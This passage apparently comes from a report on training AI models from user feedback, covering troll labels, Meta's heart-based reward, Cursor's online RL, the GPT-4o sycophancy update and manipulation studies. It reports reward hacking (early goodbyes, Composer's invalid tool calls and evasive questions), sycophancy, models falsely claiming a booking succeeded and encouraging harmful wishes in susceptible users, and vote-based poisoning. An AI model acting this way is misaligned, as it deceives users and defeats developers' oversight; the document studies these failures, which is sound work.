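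The votes still helped to improve general quality. In the smaller chatbot, training directly on them raised the share of replies rated good only from 83.3% to 85.1%, and the replies became less similar to those that experts had written. But when the researchers first trained a reward model on the votes alone and used it to label all of the chatbot's messages, the share rose to 89.5%. Adding crowdworkers' labels and safety data raised it to 90.4%. The rating came from a reward model trained on all three sources, so it may be biased towards chatbots trained on the same labels. Even so, most of the smaller chatbot's improvement in relevance and coherence seems to have come from the users' votes.

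The fall in inappropriate replies is much harder to attribute to users' flags. The full-size model learned from labels that combined the outputs of the reward model and a separate safety classifier, and the researchers discarded some examples from users who had behaved badly. Nobody trained a full-size version on users' flags alone. Evidence from the smaller model suggests that flags alone would have done little for safety.

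The conversations helped improve the safety filter, which replaced unsafe messages before users saw them. After the filter was trained on crowdworkers' labels for real conversations, its score on such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, on a measure that counts both missed messages and false alarms. The old filter had been running during those conversations, so the unsafe messages in the test were ones it had already missed. On another test with deliberately difficult messages, the new filter scored 79, compared with 86 for the old one.

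### People who teach the wrong lesson

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known warning about letting a chatbot learn from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Users had told Tay to repeat some of these messages, so the episode is an imperfect example of corrupted learning. But it showed how quickly people can organise to make a chatbot post abuse.

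The amount of abuse depends partly on the setting. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that users behaved differently towards XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, than towards Tay. BlenderBot 3 attracted far fewer hostile conversations in a small pre-launch trial than after the press and social media had discussed it.

Ju and colleagues used simulated users to measure how much wrong labels harm a classifier that learns from user feedback. They took messages that crowdworkers had already marked as safe or unsafe and divided them among the simulated users, about ten messages each. Half of the users were helpers, who labeled every message correctly. The other half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained only on the helpers' labels misclassified 4% of new messages. When the trolls' labels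 were included in training, the error rate was 31%.

The most successful remedy looked at each user's whole record. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and have it predict the labels.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions.
3. Discard all the labels from users who disagree too often.
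4. From the remaining users, discard the individual labels that disagree.

This reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Checking each label separately, without considering who had given it, reduced the rate only to 19%. When the researchers, who alone knew which labels were wrong, removed exactly those labels, the rate was 8%.

The remedy also discards good data, since only 54% of the examples it removed had wrong labels. In real use, it will exclude some honest users whose experience differs from the majority's. If a user consistently flags jokes about accents and the classifier labels those jokes acceptable, the software may treat that user as a troll.

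None of the remedies lowered the error rate when trolls wrote only offensive messages, avoided obvious swear words and marked every message safe. The rate was 21% with ordinary training, and it rose to 28% with the method that had done best against ordinary trolls. This seems to be because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so nothing in it showed that the trolls' labels were wrong.

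Real votes were less corrupt than the invented ones, and cleaning them helped less. When Xu and colleagues removed unreliable users from the BlenderBot votes, the reward model's accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers was probably ordinary difference of opinion, which no troll filter can remove. A determined attacker could still do serious harm. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's votes can plant false content in a model that serves everyone.

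### Complaints in ordinary conversation

Few people press the feedback buttons, so researchers have looked for feedback in what users write next, such as "that's wrong" or "great job". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large public collections of chatbot conversations for such feedback. In long conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and complaints were much more common than praise.

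The praise was risky training material. User messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read these messages and found that users often praised a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing, and some encouraged it to go further. If a developer treats all praise as approval of the preceding answer, the model learns to comply with such requests. This can happen without any trolling, because these users mean their praise.

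The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write a new answer to the original request. In one version it saw the complaint, and in another it didn't. For comparison, it also answered randomly chosen requests. The researchers then trained two small models on the new answers, and tried KTO with praise and complaints as the good and bad labels. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short handwritten tasks, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. These are the results for one of the collections, WildChat, with higher scores being better:

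| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

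New answers that used the complaint gave the best results on the easier test, but on the harder test they did worse than the other two kinds of new answer. The results for random requests show that much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, without any help from users. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps when a question is vague but gets in the way when the user has given precise instructions.

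Poor labels may also have contributed. When the software classified every user message in a conversation as praise, complaint or neither, its labels matched those of human annotators only 55% of the time. A message can also contain both praise and complaint, as when a user writes "good answer" and then asks for the missing steps, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that most collections still keep only one signal for each turn or an overall score.

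Neither benchmark measures whether answers are offensive, so the experiment is evidence about usefulness. Its main sign of possible harm is the praise for improper answers.

### Safety after further training

Several experiments from 2026 help explain why output that users like better is not necessarily safer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on raw conversations, using each follow-up message as a hint about how the previous answer should have differed. The models followed instructions better, and irrelevant follow-ups did little damage. But the method cannot by itself separate well-meant corrections from attempts to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. The risk is greatest when the model keeps adapting to one person, who can push it a little further each time.

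Even harmless data can weaken earlier safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) took a model trained on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 9,000 ordinary requests, trained it on between 1,000 and 10,000 more ordinary examples, and measured how harmful its output was. The harmful score changed little after a small amount of extra training, rose with more, and then levelled off. These examples did not come from user feedback, but a developer who retrains on thousands of well-liked, inoffensive replies could plausibly get the same effect, and no individual reply would look like the cause.

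*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents could keep their safety training through later training for helpfulness. It used other AI models to score safety and helpfulness separately. Chatbots may not keep safety training in the same way as agents that carry out tasks. Separate scores are a good idea for both, because a single measure of quality can go up while safety goes down.

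Large products don't always publish such a measure. Nie and colleagues reported that over 15 versions of Meta's characters, the share of harmless user requests that the model wrongly refused fell from over 20% to under 5%, and its tone became less preachy. Meta also blocks unsafe replies automatically and tests each version before release. But the report's main response measures cover refusals, tone, length and formatting, not how often the model produces something offensive. Fewer wrong refusals help users, but they could also result from the model becoming less careful.

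A developer can also act on reports without retraining the model. *LiSA* (2026) notes that failures are rare, users report them only occasionally and repeated retraining is often impractical. It proposes turning those reports into reusable rules for a guardrail, a separate check on what an AI agent does. A similar check in the email assistant could block harsh verdicts in replies to supervisors soon after the first few complaints. The model would still write "It was terrible", so the employee would be protected only when the check recognised it.

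## Live tests and failures when user approval became a training target

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each trained a widely used product on signs that users liked its output, then tested the new version on real users. Approval usually rose, as expected when a company trains for it, so the tests are more useful for seeing what else changed.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one, often because the user is ending a chat on a warm note. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts as a training signal. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to come back. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the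 user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and added its prediction to two other scores:

$$J = 0.7\,H + 0.3\,S + w\,L$$

$H$ is a helpfulness score based on paid annotators' choices, $S$ is a safety score that falls when a reply is harmful, and $L$ is the predicted chance that a reply gets a heart. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in $w$, the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million messages for each version.

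| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Wrong refusals in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 28% rise is well beyond chance, but the 9.7% rise is uncertain because hearts are rare. Even with a million messages, its margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The real margin is wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user may send dozens.

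Han and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a gain in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Helpfulness fell at both weights, and much further at the higher one. Safety violations rose by more than one percentage point in both versions, even though safety was part of the training.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too early. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The version with the highest weight overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes answered a greeting as if the chat were over. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The early goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, because they earn hearts without improving the conversation.

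The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, the rise in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would add only about 2% to total hearts. Much of the rest seems to come from a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Many users probably enjoyed the change, but people who ask for help with a relationship sometimes need to hear something unwelcome.

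Training on hearts also penalized correct refusals. A user who asks for a message to humiliate a former partner may leave a heart if the chatbot writes it, but almost certainly won't if it refuses. In the data, the justified refusal looks the same as a dull or useless reply, so the reward model learned to give refusals low scores. The researchers tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they left the examples in and relied on the safety score to counteract them.

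That was a weak defence because each score applied to a different set of messages. The safety score covered messages designed to provoke harmful replies, while the heart score covered messages from Meta's ordinary users. A polite request for something cruel could easily be among the ordinary users' messages, where training did not reward refusing.

### Cursor's code completion

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of that name, retrains on users' behaviour much more often. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

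$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 25%. This is a display threshold like the ones discussed earlier, but the model learns it during training instead of relying on a separate filter. The real reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's length, which should reduce the bias towards short suggestions that GitHub found when it trained for acceptance.

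The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so each update makes the old examples outdated. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects users' responses and starts the next round of training within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of its suggestions.

These two figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If they had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before (Cursor does not publish the real rate), they would now accept about 253 of 790. Rejections would fall from 750 to 537, so programmers would get about as much help with fewer interruptions.

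These figures don't measure offensive suggestions, though. The reward has no term for harm, so the model gets the same 0.25 penalty for a rejected insult as for a rejected bracket.

### Two loopholes in Composer's rewards

Composer, Cursor's agent, can edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a retrained version about every five hours, after checking it against a set of programming tests. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller changes are. Some users may also have complained less because they waited less.

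During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

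The other loophole was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of editing. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful edit earns 1, a failed one earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so asking is the better choice. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the rate of editing began to fall sharply. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, which is useful because it's often right not to suggest code, but an agent can't help by avoiding a task it has been asked to do.

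Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done and will complain, which turns each attempted hack into "a bug report". The argument is convincing for an agent that asks too many questions, since the user can see that no code has appeared, but less so when the user can't see the fault or likes the result. Earlier evidence from coding sessions included many cases of agents misreporting their own work, and a false report of success could easily reduce the number of dissatisfied messages for a while.

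Cursor's published measures all concern usefulness. None records whether Composer wrote something offensive or took a harmful action, so they do not yet show that rapid retraining reduces inappropriate output.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI already used other rewards in training, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers.

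The new version did well in A/B tests and in offline tests, which compare a model's answers on fixed sets of questions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users in the A/B tests preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

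Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clearly they said why. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests. According to the employees, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the testers' concerns rested on an impression. The numbers OpenAI did have were favourable, and it decided to go ahead with the release.

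The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

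OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from OpenAI's internal investigation, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

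The restored version also suggests that the votes were not the only cause. It dated from late March, before the new reward, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI restored it anyway to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April version was live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of them.

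### Whether people rate flattery higher

A general preference for sycophantic answers would help explain the A/B results. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people have this preference, using three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

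Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. But the supportive replies also made them more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their belief that they were right was 25% stronger than in the critical group, and their willingness to make amends was 10% lower. If these participants had been voting on answers in a real product, their votes would have favoured the ones that harmed their judgement.

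The experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral version, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, with three versions of the same model instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Each version first answered factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

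They then had 200 people each discuss three political questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and participants were also less satisfied with it. They trusted it less than they did the ordinary assistant. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary assistant, so beyond a certain point more flattery did not increase approval. The ordinary assistant was already quite agreeable. In separate tests it matched users' stated views in 72–80% of cases, while a neutral model would do so in half.

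Naveed and Fain caution that the objective version may have scored lower for its tone rather than for disagreeing, since their instructions changed both. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody knowingly chose a wrong answer. In another part of the study, 198 people wrote complaint emails about the wrong headphones or noisy neighbours, then revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality. Agreeable feedback may therefore do little harm to a short, simple email, although an AI model graded the emails and could have missed differences in tact.

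Not everyone wants flattery. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, which people tend to view favourably, from obsequiousness, which they don't. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9% of the online discussions examined contained serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users said they could no longer trust its judgement, while others valued the support.

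This could explain why the same GPT-4o update pleased people in A/B tests but provoked an outcry a few days later. A warm answer is pleasant in one person's conversation, but much less convincing when everybody is posting screenshots of similar praise. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may differ from those who voted.

### Training on a few susceptible users

An average rating can also hide differences in how a model treats users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. They repeatedly collected votes, updated the model with KTO and had the new version talk to more simulated users.

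In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and voted for answers that encouraged it. The model had safety training, and almost all its advice was sensible at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage such wishes. In another setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

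The researchers then made the setting about harmful wishes more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Each user's short description contained clues, such as being gullible or depending heavily on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on these particular clues.

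This is personalisation working as designed, because each group got the answers it voted for. It also makes the harm hard to find. When 2% of conversations come from susceptible users, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of containing none of them. A standard test without the relevant clues may never trigger the behaviour. This model scored the same on tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

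Language models played all the users, and they may be easier to please with bad advice than people are. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. They also trained until the votes stopped improving, whereas a company might stop earlier. But the result requires only a small minority of users who reward harmful answers and a model that can recognise them, and chatbots with memory have far more information about their users than a short description provides. The researchers saw the same problem in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that it occurs in a live product.

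### Other rewards and independent checks

Developers who train models on user approval can reply that no sensible company uses approval alone. Other rewards can limit its effect, and independent checks can stop a bad version before release.

Cursor's experience supports this reply for faults that show up in some other measure. The broken tool calls and missing edits both did, and staff could fix the reward once they noticed them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar monitoring during training on simulated tasks. The model began to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the command terminal, and the company added rewards to correct such habits as they appeared. Somebody still has to recognise a habit as bad, which is easier when a code comment is full of reasoning than when an answer is slightly too sympathetic.

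Balancing the weights is less reliable. At Meta, the smaller weight on hearts prevented the worst goodbyes, but safety violations rose about as much as with the larger one. In a weighted sum, a gain on one score can offset a loss on another. Adding a reward also dilutes the existing ones. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, helpfulness falls from 70% to 54% of the total weight (0.7/1.3), and safety from 30% to 23%. OpenAI suspected that something similar had weakened its main reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high. A warm goodbye could then earn credit at the end of a chat but not in answer to "hello". They had not yet tried this, and it would work only to the extent that flattery lowers the helpfulness score.

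In the simulations, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data, even ones the user had liked. This often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding general safety data made little difference to the chatbot's encouragement of harmful wishes, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

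Even with real people and random assignment, an A/B test is not a fully independent check on training if it measures hearts, votes or daily use, because the training tried to increase much the same thing. Such a test can still catch some failures, as it did with the twelfth version of Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model based on users' conversations scored this version above the previous one 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, use of the characters fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

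That check catches a version people like less than predicted, but it doesn't catch one they like too much. The eleventh version had raised the same measure of use by 18.2%, but it had also used far more emojis, which Meta later decided to reduce.

Users also change their behaviour during a test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its score by leading people to send requests it handles well, without getting better at any request. If programmers learn that an agent manages only small edits, they may stop giving it large ones, and the share of edits they keep will rise. People can also need time to discover what a new feature has improved. A short test can therefore be too favourable or too harsh.

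A check is more independent when its result doesn't depend on whether users were pleased. One such check is a fixed test of whether the model tells someone that an obviously bad plan is good. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, three years before OpenAI's update. Another such check is review by trained testers, who at OpenAI noticed the problem that the A/B test had missed. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results look good.

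Such a commitment can be hard to keep. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Testers who objected to a popular but flattering version would then be arguing against a company target as well as the A/B results.
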